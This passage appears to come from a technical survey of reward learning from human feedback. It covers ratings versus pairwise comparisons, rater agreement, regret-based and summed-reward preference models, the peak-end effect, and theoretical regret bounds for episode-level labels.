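Koppol's participants, who judged whole landings, found it easier to give a thumbs up or down than to compare landings. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same with clips of one to two seconds. Twenty people spent 30 minutes each on two tasks, rating single clips good or bad and choosing between pairs of clips, in random order with a break between. Each person trained one of three simulated robots: a cheetah that should run fast, a swimmer, or a one-legged hopper that should do a backflip.

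Participants took about 4.3 seconds to give a rating and 6.9 seconds to make a comparison. For the cheetah, comparisons took more than twice as long as ratings, mainly because many of the clips looked alike. Participants also described comparing as more demanding and more discouraging. They liked the two methods equally overall, though one person preferred comparing because it was more challenging.

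In half an hour, people rated about 420 clips or made about 260 comparisons, which showed them about 520 clips. Comparing was therefore slower per answer but faster per clip. Applying the same ratio to long episodes would be misleading, because watching takes up most of the time there and the judge has to remember the first video while watching the second.

White's group also measured what the simulated bodies learned, which Koppol's group had not. Both methods got the same half-hour of human time, so the results compare how much a system learns from equal amounts of a person's work. The cheetah and the swimmer did about as well with ratings as with comparisons, or better, though the evidence for "better" is thin. One person's ratings produced a cheetah with a negative final score, while everyone else's cheetahs, by either method, ended above zero. Ratings came out ahead in a separate analysis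 of the three best of the seven trainers for each body, but picking people by their results can make a method look better than it is.

One of the researchers also tried scales with two to eight grades on the cheetah, three times each. Three to seven grades worked better than two or eight. This fits the idea that adding grades conveys more information until people can no longer tell the grades apart, but all the ratings came from one expert.

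Comparisons can also tire people. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how fast an assistive robot should move in the kitchen, how often it should notify its user, and how far away it should stay. Participants watched videos of the robot and gave their preferences in three ways: filling in a questionnaire, comparing pairs of robot settings, and commenting freely in speech or text after seeing the task in phases.

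Comparing every pair of $m$ options takes $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, so the 18 options in this study required 153. The researchers stopped everyone after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, by which time people had completed 41 comparisons on average, at about 44 seconds each. At that pace, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. The questionnaire took 4 minutes and 10 seconds, and the free comments took 6 minutes and 16 seconds. People rated comparing as more burdensome than commenting on all six scales of the NASA questionnaire. The tiredness also carried over for one person, who commented straight after the comparisons and reported far more effort and frustration than the others.

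The study had only ten participants and set out to ask them about every pair, which is an extreme design. A system that chose which pairs to ask about, as Bıyık's group proposed, would need fewer comparisons, though Shankar's group doubt that the number would be low enough for these users. The pairs also showed different settings of the robot rather than two complete attempts at a task. Even so, a judgment that is easy once can be hard to repeat 40 times, particularly for someone who tires quickly. Giving free comments took two minutes longer than filling in the questionnaire, yet people found it less mentally and physically demanding. The researchers didn't test which method produced the best robot behaviour, partly because nobody finished the comparisons.

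### Whether people agree with each other

None of these experiments had people judge the same recordings by step, by segment and by episode and then compared how well they agreed. Such a test would say more about reliability than any measure of effort. It would also have to allow for agreement by chance, which can be very different at different lengths. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

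where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

If two people label the steps of a drive and each call 95% of them fine, they would agree on 90.5% of the steps by chance alone. If they actually agree on 93%, kappa is only 0.26. If they instead label whole drives, each call half of them good and agree on 85%, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. The episode labels are much more reliable even though their raw agreement is lower.

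Averaging noisy step scores can give a reliable judgment of the whole episode. If someone scores 15 moments and each score is off by about 20 points in a random direction, the average is off by only about 5. Averaging doesn't help if the person is consistently 20 points stricter than everyone else. Cabi's annotators agreed on which moments were better but not on the numbers, which is closer to the second case. A study of agreement would therefore need to compare episode totals as well as step scores.

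People can also agree on an answer that misleads the robot. In the tea run where the robot dropped the cup and failed, the quality scores at the end still averaged 91. The middle half of those scores lay within 10 points of each other, compared with 17.5 points for the progress estimates.

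## What people's judgments of a stretch of behaviour measure

When a person prefers one clip of a robot to another, most reward models are trained as if the steps in the preferred clip add up to more reward. But the person may be judging how well the robot chose its actions, where it ended up, or the one moment they remember best. A system trained on the wrong assumption about what people are judging can learn the wrong thing, even if they answer carefully and agree with one another.

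### Summed reward or distance from the best

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two accounts of how people choose. In the partial-return model, which Christiano's group used, a person compares the summed rewards of the two segments. In the regret model, they compare how far each segment falls short of the best the robot could have done:

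$$P_{\text{return}}(A \succ B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum r_A - \sum r_B\Big), \qquad P_{\text{regret}}(A \succ B) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big).$$

If chance plays no part, the regret of a segment that starts in situation $s_0$ and ends in situation $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return the robot would get from situation $s$ by behaving as well as possible. The formula starts with what was achievable at the beginning, then subtracts what the robot collected and what it can still achieve at the end. A flawless segment has a regret of 0, and every other segment has a positive regret.

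Their example is a car near a brick wall. In clip A, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In clip B, the car is about to crash when the clip starts but only scrapes the wall. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1, a crash has a reward of −10 and every other step has a reward of 0.

| | Best achievable at the start | Reward in the clip | Best achievable at the end | Regret |
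|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: heads for the wall, now too close to stop | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| B: escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The partial-return model gives clip A a 73% chance of being preferred, because nothing bad has happened in it yet. The regret model predicts that clip B will almost certainly be preferred, and most people would surely choose B too.

Raters need to know more under the regret model, including what the car could have done and what is likely to happen after the clip. If the car in clip A could still swerve and escape with a scrape, the clip's regret would be 1 instead of 10, and the predicted chance of choosing B would fall to 73%. A rater who misjudges the braking distance can therefore give the wrong answer despite reasoning correctly from that estimate.

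Chance complicates matters, because a bad decision can turn out well. The general version of regret therefore scores the decisions and ignores the luck:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving as well as possible afterwards, and $A^*$ is the optimal advantage. Buying a lottery ticket has positive regret under this formula even if the ticket wins. Knox's group suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how the researcher asks.

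The two models agree about complete episodes that start in the same situation, as long as chance plays no part. Both episodes then have the same value at the start and nothing left to gain at the end, so only their summed rewards can differ. This is a good argument for judging whole episodes, even if they are no easier to judge. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* relies on this agreement and compares full trajectories, because calculating regret for short segments would have taken too much computation in its more realistic tasks. Where chance matters, as with a reckless merge that usually ends well, the two models can disagree about whole episodes too.

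### What people's choices followed

Knox's group tested both models with a simulated delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50, and either one ended the episode. Each move cost one or two dollars depending on the road surface, coins were worth a dollar, and roadblocks cost a dollar. Online workers learned these rules, drove the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. The researchers removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

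Each model's score is the logarithmic penalty described earlier, averaged over all the answers. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.69. The partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 54% and 57% for the choice people made. The regret model describes people's choices better, but both models predict individual answers poorly.

Pairs with the same difference in summed reward give more direct evidence that people don't simply add up rewards. Among these pairs, people still tended to choose the segment that improved the van's position more, which the sum can't explain.

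The researchers then trained policies on portions of the data. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both always did, though the regret model's driving was nearly always slightly better. The regret model's main advantage in this small world was that it needed fewer human labels.

The comparison favoured the partial-return model in one way, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help it. Without that batch, its policies did worse than a van that moved at random. But the raters knew the exact value of everything on the map, which nobody knows when judging a real drive. The regret method also needs more computation, since it has to estimate the best possible behaviour again each time its guess about the rewards changes. This was manageable for the van, whose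 reward depended on only six features, but it would be much harder for a robot that works from camera images.

### What comparisons can't reveal

Suppose the van gets −1 for every move and nothing else. A direct route of 5 moves has a return of −5 and a detour of 20 moves has a return of −20, so the van should arrive in as few moves as possible. If we add 2 to every reward, each move earns +1. The direct route now has a return of 5 and the detour 20, and a van that never arrives collects reward forever, so the best policy is to avoid the destination.

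Comparisons of equally long clips can't distinguish these two cases if people judge by summed reward. Two clips of two moves each both sum to −2 in the first case and to 2 in the second, so the difference is 0 in both cases. In general, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $cn$ to the sum of every clip of $n$ steps, and this cancels when the model subtracts one sum from the other, so more comparisons of this kind don't help. The constant that the software learns is unrelated to what people want, but it can determine whether the robot finishes its job. Knox's group report that the partial-return model performed catastrophically badly in their tasks until they added a workaround.

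If people judge by regret, their answers do contain the missing information. With a reward of −1 per move, two moves towards the destination have a regret of 0. Two moves away have a regret of 4, because the van wastes two moves and needs two more to get back. With a reward of +1 per move, driving into the destination would be a serious mistake, and people would mark it down.

Another solution is to make every episode equally long, as Christiano's group did. The constant then adds the same amount to every return, so their ranking doesn't change. Comparing complete episodes of different lengths also works in principle. The return for the 5-move route is 15 higher than for the 20-move route at −1 per move and 15 lower at +1, so a person who prefers the quick delivery rules out +1. This only works if the person takes the length of the episodes into account.

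Summed reward has another weakness when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a car can stay behind a lorry, for a reward of 0, or overtake, which fails half the time and then has a reward of −2. If the reward for a successful overtake is 2.2, overtaking averages 0.1 and is the right decision. If it is 1.8, overtaking averages −0.1 and is the wrong one. A person who always picks the clip with the higher sum will rank the successful overtake first, staying behind second and the failed overtake last in both cases, so their answers don't show which decision is right.

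A little inconsistency in people's answers helps the software work out how much they value an outcome. Under the logistic formula, they would prefer the successful overtake to staying behind 90% of the time if it is worth 2.2, and 86% of the time if it is worth 1.8. With enough answers, the software could tell these two values apart. Knox's group prove that the software doesn't need this inconsistency when answers are based on regret, because a person who judges decisions would prefer even a failed overtake to staying behind if overtaking was the right choice. The proof assumes unlimited answers about every possible pair of segments, so it doesn't show how many answers a robot needs.

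Comparisons of single steps can't show how much people care about a result now compared with one later, because the sum of rewards over one step includes no later rewards.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Software that assumes people judge by summed reward often works well in practice, although their answers fit regret better. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. If people judge by regret, the number the software learns for each step estimates the optimal advantage, which is a fairly good substitute for a reward.

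In the shirt example, gripping the hem leads to success 90% of the time and gripping the collar 30% of the time. If these are the only choices, their optimal advantages are 0 and −0.6. No action has an optimal advantage above 0, so a robot reaches the highest possible total, 0, by choosing the best action every time. Using optimal advantages as rewards therefore leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It can also speed up learning, because the robot gets the −0.6 as soon as it grips the collar, before the shirt comes out crooked.

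Small errors in the learned numbers can spoil this. Smoothing a shirt that is already flat wastes a moment, so its optimal advantage might be −0.01. If the learned numbers are all 0.02 too high, smoothing earns +0.01 each time, and the robot can collect more by smoothing indefinitely than by finishing. If the numbers are too low, every step lowers the robot's total, so it learns to end the episode. That might be acceptable for laundry, but it would be a serious fault in a robot meant to keep patrolling a building.

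The researchers compared two ways of using the learned numbers in 1,080 simulated runs across 90 small grid worlds. One method treated the numbers as rewards, and the other took the action with the highest number in each situation. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers had correctly predicted the better method from whether the robot could gain by going round in a loop. Mistakenly treating the numbers as rewards is therefore usually harmless, at least in small worlds with simulated raters. When it does matter, it affects whether the robot finishes.

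Adding imaginary steps with a reward of 0 after the end of each episode brought the highest number in each situation closer to 0, but not all the way. Choosing the action with the highest number avoids the problem completely, because adding the same constant to every number doesn't change which one is highest.

### Scores that depend on the learner's past

The regret model compares behaviour with the best possible behaviour. People who score single steps live seem to compare each step with what the learner usually does. That would explain why trainers in the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues tended to praise a virtual dog's detour if the dog had behaved worse before, and to scold it otherwise. The detour was never the best route, so its optimal advantage was always negative. When the dog had behaved worse before, the median score for the detour was +24, but the average was +9.8 because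 some people scored it much lower.

Measuring against the robot's usual behaviour gives the ordinary advantage, which changes as the robot learns. Suppose the robot can also grip the shirt by the sleeve, which works 10% of the time.

| | Advantage while the robot nearly always grips the sleeve | Advantage once it nearly always grips the hem |
|---|---|---|
| Collar grip (30% success) | +0.2 | −0.6 |
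| Hem grip (90% success) | +0.8 | 0 |

A trainer who follows these numbers praises the collar grip early on and criticises it later. They also praise the hem grip less and less as it becomes routine. MacGlashan's group consider this good teaching because it always points the learner towards something better and lets the trainer gradually stop giving feedback.

But when people praise the hem grip less, a system that treats feedback as a fixed score for each action may rate the grip lower. MacGlashan's group describe a robot trained with TAMER, the key-press method from 2009, that unlearned good behaviour in this way. Adding up praise as reward can encourage a robot to work slowly, and can also make it keep repeating a praised sequence without finishing the task.

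The COACH algorithm, introduced in "Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback", treats each score as an advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than what the robot's current policy would usually do. It uses the score to make the action more or less likely. The paper proves that if the scores are true advantages, the policy settles at a point where no small change improves it. But trainers can only estimate the advantage, because they have to guess the policy from what they have seen the robot do.

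Comparisons are less sensitive to this shift. In the table, the hem grip is 0.6 above the collar grip both early and late in training, because the robot's usual behaviour raises or lowers both numbers equally. A person who compares the two grips from the same starting position should therefore give the same answer throughout training, whereas a verdict of "good" or "bad" on a single step or episode can change as the robot's usual behaviour changes.

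### Teaching people what to judge

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. They used the delivery van again and measured whether people's choices moved towards summed reward or towards regret, compared with a group they had not tried to influence.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
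|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each segment's sum or regret on screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people, then gave them a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

Showing raters the numbers isn't possible in real work, because anyone who could calculate them would already know the reward and wouldn't need raters. Teaching is more realistic, but people who learned to calculate regret with the van didn't apply it any better than untrained people in a game about a spaceship. The people taught regret reported more trouble concentrating than those taught to add up rewards, and the researchers suspect they were tired. Untrained people were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for teaching to improve their judgments.

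One easy change is to reword the question. The neutral version asked which path people preferred, while two others asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved people's choices slightly towards summed reward. The question about decisions had no clear effect on their choices, but policies learned from its answers reached near-optimal driving more often than policies learned from answers to the neutral question.

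The researchers repeated the test with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly. Neither of their new questions significantly shifted people towards the model it was meant to encourage. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, but it moved them towards judging decisions instead. With nine or ten people per group, these tests could easily miss a modest effect or exaggerate one, but they show that a question may not have the effect its author expects.

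People can also learn to judge behaviour by a model that leaves out information the robot needs. Raters trained with the van to add up rewards did so more faithfully than untrained raters, but the software learned to drive less well from the trained raters' answers. The researchers blame the weaknesses of summed reward, such as the undetermined constant.

### How people remember an episode

Summed reward and regret are both totals, so under either model a robot that makes the same mistake four times should look four times as bad as one that makes it once. Psychologists have found that people often don't judge extended experiences by adding up their parts.

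In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students did the short trial first. The researchers then asked which trial they would rather repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. Anyone who wanted less pain should have chosen the short trial, because the longer one included all the same pain and more.

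On a scale from 0 to 14, average discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell to about 5.7 by the end of the long one. If discomfort had been steady for the first minute and then fallen evenly, its total, summed over each second, would have been about 504 for the short trial and 716 for the long one. But the average of the worst and last moments is higher for the short trial, at 8.4 compared with about 7. This average predicts people's choices better than the total does, which is known as the peak-end rule. Of the 21 people whose discomfort clearly fell at the end, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11, who felt little or no improvement, split almost evenly.

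Length also made little difference to pleasant experiences. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students film clips of scenes such as penguins diving and waves breaking. The pleasant clips lasted about 37 seconds in the short version and 111 in the long one. The students rated their overall pleasure at 50 out of 100 for the short versions and 53 for the long ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined the results of many such studies and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration.

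Someone judging a robot isn't in pain, so the closest evidence comes from people judging somebody else's experience. Kahneman's group describe an earlier experiment in which people read another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes. These readers considered the sequence 2, 5, 8, 4 less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it contains the same discomfort plus five more minutes. The group also report that when doctors and nurses judged patients' overall discomfort during a bowel examination, their judgments depended mostly on the worst and final moments. The examinations lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length had no effect on these judgments.

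If people judge drives in the same way, their ratings will miss some important differences. Each minute of a half-hour drive might get a badness score of 8 if it includes a dangerous merge and 1 otherwise. A drive with one dangerous merge then totals 37, and a drive with four totals 58. If both drives end calmly, the worst minute scores 8 and the last minute scores 1 in each, so both have a peak-end average of 4.5. A rater who judges this way will notice that something dangerous happened but not how often. They may also ignore whether a robot took one minute or two to fold a shirt, in which case comparing complete episodes won't settle whether the robot should hurry.

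A tea-making robot that had dropped its cup still received high final quality ratings, which suggests that recent events can outweigh earlier ones when people judge robots too. But people were rating the robot at intervals and may have thought the question was only about its latest movements, in which case the ratings don't show that they remembered the whole run badly.

The end can also deserve extra weight, as it does when a robot folds a shirt. A robot that fumbles and recovers has done better than one that fumbles and gives up. The cold-water volunteers had no such reason to prefer the longer trial. A strong end effect in robot ratings would therefore be a mistake in some tasks and correct in others, and researchers could tell which only if they knew what the raters wanted.

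Kahneman's group think people don't always ignore duration, and that when they do, they usually still have the information. Of their 32 volunteers, 17 correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer. Back (2025) reports that peak and end effects in people's judgments of their own well-being depended on whether the question was global or more specific. Researchers could therefore ask someone labelling a drive how many times the car came too close to another vehicle, as well as whether the drive was good.

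## Mathematical results on learning from one label per episode

Nobody has settled whether people judge an episode by adding up its rewards, evaluating its decisions or remembering its worst moment. Researchers who study episode labels mathematically usually assume an answer and express it as a formula that turns a trajectory into a label. They then study how much performance a system loses while it learns from such labels.

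### Learning regret

Suppose the best possible policy folds a shirt successfully 90% of the time and a new robot manages 50%. Each early attempt costs 0.4 successes on average, compared with what was possible. Learning regret adds up these losses over $K$ episodes:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V^* - V^{\pi_k}\big),$$

where $V^*$ is the value of the best policy at the start of an episode and $V^{\pi_k}$ is the value of the policy the robot used in episode $k$.

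A robot that never improves loses 0.4 in every episode, so its learning regret is 40 after 100 episodes and 4,000 after 10,000. If regret instead grows with the square root of the number of episodes $K$, say as $4\sqrt{K}$, it is also 40 after 100 episodes but only 400 after 10,000. The average loss per episode has then fallen from 0.4 to 0.04 and keeps falling towards zero, so a system whose regret grows with $\sqrt{K}$ is learning. Learning can still be slow, because halving the average loss takes four times as many episodes.

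An upper bound guarantees that one algorithm's regret stays below some formula. A lower bound gives a level of regret that no algorithm can beat on the hardest tasks. Both usually omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they are more useful for identifying what slows learning than for predicting how many episodes a robot will need.

### When the label is a total

Efroni and colleagues assume that the label is the sum of all the rewards in the episode, plus some random noise. The robot knows what it did at each step but not what any step was worth. It can often work this out, because the same kinds of step recur in different combinations. Suppose there are only three kinds, and three episodes get these labels:

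| Episode | Folds | Smoothings | Drops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |

Episode 2 has one more fold and one fewer smoothing than episode 3, and its total is 1.2 higher, so a fold is worth 1.2 more than a smoothing. If a smoothing is worth $s$, episode 1 gives $4(s + 1.2) + 2s = 3.6$, so $s = -0.2$ and a fold is worth 1. Episode 2 then gives −2 for a drop, so all three values can be found from episode totals without anyone judging individual steps.

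Noise spoils the arithmetic a little. If the label for episode 2 comes out at 2.1 instead of 1.8, the same method gives 1.1 for a fold, −0.4 for a smoothing and −1.9 for a drop. With many noisy episodes, no set of rewards fits every total exactly, so Efroni's group use least squares, which picks the rewards with the smallest squared errors overall:

$$\hat r = (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top v.$$

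Here $D$ is the table of counts with one row per episode, $v$ is the list of totals, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stops the estimates from becoming extreme when there is little data.

The method fails if the robot always does the same thing. From a hundred episodes with four folds and two smoothings each, the robot could learn what that combination is worth, but not what a single fold or smoothing is worth. It has to vary its behaviour, and Efroni's group give two ways to do this. One picks the policy with the highest estimated return plus a bonus for combinations of steps that the robot knows little about. If the robot already knows how its actions change the situation, learning regret is at most about $SAH\sqrt{K}$, for $S$ situations, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, but finding that policy is computationally hard. The other, Thompson sampling, adds random noise to the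 estimated rewards, with more noise where they are less certain, and follows the best policy for the altered rewards. This is easy to compute but raises the bound to $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt{K}$. With 10 situations and 4 actions, the factor in front of $H\sqrt{K}$ rises from 40 to about 253.

A simpler approach skips the reward estimates and makes whatever the robot did in high-scoring episodes more likely. Efroni's group point out that the number of episodes this needs can grow exponentially with $H$ when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

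Later work allows rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) proves regret of about $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ in that case if the robot knows the effects of its actions, and shows that no algorithm can do substantially better. So drifting standards needn't prevent learning from totals, although regret here is measured against the best single policy in hindsight, which may not be very good if the standards drift a lot.

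To learn from one label per episode, the robot needs a record of what it did. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Zhuo's group that regret can grow exponentially with episode length if the system sees only the total reward and not the trajectory. Robots and cars normally keep logs, so this problem would arise if those logs were discarded.

### When the label is yes or no

A good-or-bad label is more realistic than a total. Chatterji and colleagues describe each trajectory by a list of features, such as the number of drops and the time taken. A hidden weight for each feature determines the trajectory's score, and with it the chance of a "good" label. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

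1. Estimate the weights from all the labels so far, by finding the ones that make those labels most probable.
2. Predict each possible trajectory's chance of a "good" label, and add a bonus if its features are unfamiliar or if it includes actions whose effects the robot has rarely seen.
3. Choose the policy with the highest expected prediction, bonuses included.
4. Run one episode, get the label, and update the records.

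The bonuses raise the robot's estimates of how well untried behaviors will work. If it tries one and the result is bad, the estimate falls and the robot tries something else.

Chatterji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, one yes-or-no label per episode is enough to learn from, with regret that grows with $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes. With a reward at every step, the best possible rate is about $\sqrt{HSAK}$, where $H$ is the episode length, $S$ the number of situations and $A$ the number of actions. Their bound has extra factors for the episode length, the number of situations and the number of features, as well as a factor $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the scores that can occur. $\kappa$ is about 4 if scores stay close to 0 and about 150 if they can reach 5.

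These factors can be enormous. For example, a task about the size of Chatterji's simulation has a grid of 150 points, four possible moves and 30 steps. With one feature for each combination of point, move and step, there are 18,000 features. Even with $\kappa = 4$ and without the constants and logarithms, the bound stays above one lost success per episode, which is the worst possible result, until the robot has completed more than $10^{30}$ episodes. With ten well-chosen features, that number falls to roughly 300 million. A real robot could learn far sooner, but the theorem only guarantees that it learns eventually.

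The theorem also requires someone to know the right features in advance, and the judge to apply the same weights throughout training. The number of situations must be limited, because the algorithm counts how often each action has led from one situation to another. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly all its counts would be 0 or 1.

Maximising the chance of a "good" label can also encourage risk-taking. Suppose a robot reaches the last stage with a score of −3. It can finish safely, which leaves the score unchanged, or gamble on an action that adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. Finishing safely gives it a 5% chance of a "good" label, and gambling gives it 14%. If its score is +3 instead, finishing safely gives 95% and gambling gives 86%. The best action therefore depends on how the episode has gone so far, even when the robot's present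 situation is the same. Training a car this way would reward more reckless driving after a serious mistake, because the drive would probably be labelled "bad" anyway.

Policies that depend on the whole history are also hard to search through. Chatterji's group gives a version of the algorithm that runs efficiently if an episode's features are the sum of its steps' features and the robot can reach every kind of step often enough. The regret of this version grows somewhat faster than $\sqrt{K}$.

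### Cutting the episode into segments

Du and colleagues instead use an algorithm that infers the underlying rewards from the yes-or-no labels and maximises their sum, which removes the reason to gamble after a bad start. They also divide each episode into $m$ segments of equal length and give each segment its own label, so $m = 1$ means one label per episode and $m = H$ means one per step.

With yes-or-no labels, the bound on learning regret contains the factor

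$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\, r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a single step. For an episode of 100 steps with rewards of up to 0.1, the factor falls steeply as the segments get shorter:

| Segments per episode | Largest total in a segment | Chance of "good" at that total | Factor in learning regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.995% | 148 |
| 2 | 5 | 99.3% | 12.2 |
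| 5 | 2 | 88.1% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 73.1% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.05 |

This happens because the logistic curve is almost flat at large totals, so a small change in the total hardly changes the chance of a "good" label. At a total $x$, the slope of the curve is $1/(e^x + e^{-x} + 2)$, which is 0.105 at 2 but only 0.000045 at 10. The number of labels needed to measure a total to a given precision is proportional to 1 divided by the slope, which is about 10 at a total of 2 and 22,000 at a total of 10. Learning regret grows with the square root of this factor, which is about 148 at a total of 10.

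Du's group also prove a lower bound with nearly the same exponential factor, so a cleverer algorithm can't remove it. The lower bound also includes a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. For the episode in the table, the two factors multiply to 148 for one segment, 6.1 for five, 5.2 for ten and 10.5 for a hundred, so on the hardest tasks most of the benefit comes from the first few cuts. In the tasks used for that proof, every step in an episode is about equally good, so splitting the episode only produces weaker versions of the same judgment. In tasks where some parts go well and others badly, shorter segments can also show which parts those are.

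In their simulations, a program labelled 30,000 episodes of 100 steps each, in a world with nine situations and five actions. Learning regret fell rapidly as the number of segments per episode rose from 1 to 100, which agrees with the general pattern. Rewards went up to 0.5 per step, so the factor for a single segment is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. The system could lose at most 3 million in reward over the whole experiment, so with a factor this large the formula only means that the system may learn almost nothing in the time available.

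If each label is the sum of the rewards in a segment, dividing an episode into more segments hardly speeds up a robot's learning. Du's group prove that the number of segments appears in the regret bound only inside a logarithm, and in their simulations regret stayed nearly the same whether an episode had 1 segment or 100.

Noise explains this surprising result. Suppose the noise at each step is independent and has a standard deviation of 1. The total over 100 steps then has a standard deviation of 10. A total over 20 steps has a standard deviation of only about 4.5, but adding five of these totals to get the value of the whole episode brings it back to 10. Since the system only has to find the policy with the best total, knowing the parts gives it little advantage.

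Du's group also reduce Efroni and colleagues' bound by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, by having the system start with a set of policies chosen to minimize the largest uncertainty about any combination of rewards. The robot in the shirt example could do this by trying different mixtures of folds, smoothings and drops.

### Where the judge sets the bar

The exponential factor depends on the logistic formula's questionable assumption that a judge has a 50% chance of labeling an episode "good" when its total is 0, however long the episode is. A long drive made up of slightly positive moments is therefore almost certain to get a "good" label. But people may expect more from a long drive than from a short one.

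If the judge sets the bar at 9.5 instead of 0, drives with totals of 10 and 9 are labeled "good" 62% and 38% of the time, and one label per drive distinguishes them easily. If the bar for shorter segments is also set correctly, whole-drive labels are better than segment labels for telling which policy has the higher total, because a difference of 1 between two drives shrinks to 0.2 in each fifth of the drive. Together, the five segment labels carry only a fifth as much information about the overall difference as the single label, although they can still show where in the drive the difference arose.

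Comparing two whole drives has a similar effect, because only the difference between their totals counts. A drive with a total of 10 is preferred to one with a total of 9 about 73% of the time. The curve flattens again when one drive is much better, but then the system already has a large difference to learn from.

So the theorem of Du and colleagues is a good argument for shorter segments if judges label almost everything good or almost everything bad, but a weak one if they adjust their standards so that both labels remain common. Engineers can tell which is happening from the labels they have collected.

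### Large state spaces and unequal segments

Liu and colleagues later extended these results to tasks with too many situations to list. They assume that rewards and the effects of actions depend linearly on $d$ known features of each situation and action. A car could then learn something about a junction it has never visited from others with similar features. The bounds depend on $d$ instead of the number of situations. When labels are sums and the effects of actions are known, learning regret is about $d\sqrt{HK}$, which again hardly depends on the number of segments. For yes-or-no labels, the exponential factor remains, and a matching lower bound shows that it is unavoidable.

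The test used a simulated world with 30 situations, six actions and episodes of 24 steps. As the number of segments rose from 1 to 24, learning regret fell substantially with yes-or-no labels but changed only slightly with sums.

Liu's group also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode after seeing the trajectory. For a given number of segments, equal lengths give the lowest regret bound, so fitting the cuts to the robot's behaviour does not improve the bound over cutting at fixed intervals. Each segment adds a term that grows exponentially with its length, so one long segment can outweigh several short ones. With 100 steps and rewards of up to 0.1, the terms for five segments of 20 steps add up to about 48, while those for four segments of 10 steps and one of 60 add up to about 426. Regret depends on the square root of this sum, so this part of the bound is about three times as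 large for the unequal segments.

In simulations with four and six segments, equal lengths also gave the lowest learning regret, and regret generally rose as the lengths became more uneven. Liu's group say it is unknown whether equal segments are best or whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal ones.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea, also from Du's group, that people judge best when a segment covers one manoeuvre. Crossing a junction might take 10 seconds and parking 40. Cutting both into 10-second segments would keep the lengths equal, but the rater would have to judge a quarter of a parking attempt. The theorem doesn't account for this problem, because it assumes that labels follow the same formula wherever the cuts fall.

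### Graded labels

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* replaces the yes-or-no label with a grade. Each grade has its own hidden weights, which give it a score for every trajectory, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{grade } i) = \frac{e^{\text{score}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\text{score}_j}}.$$

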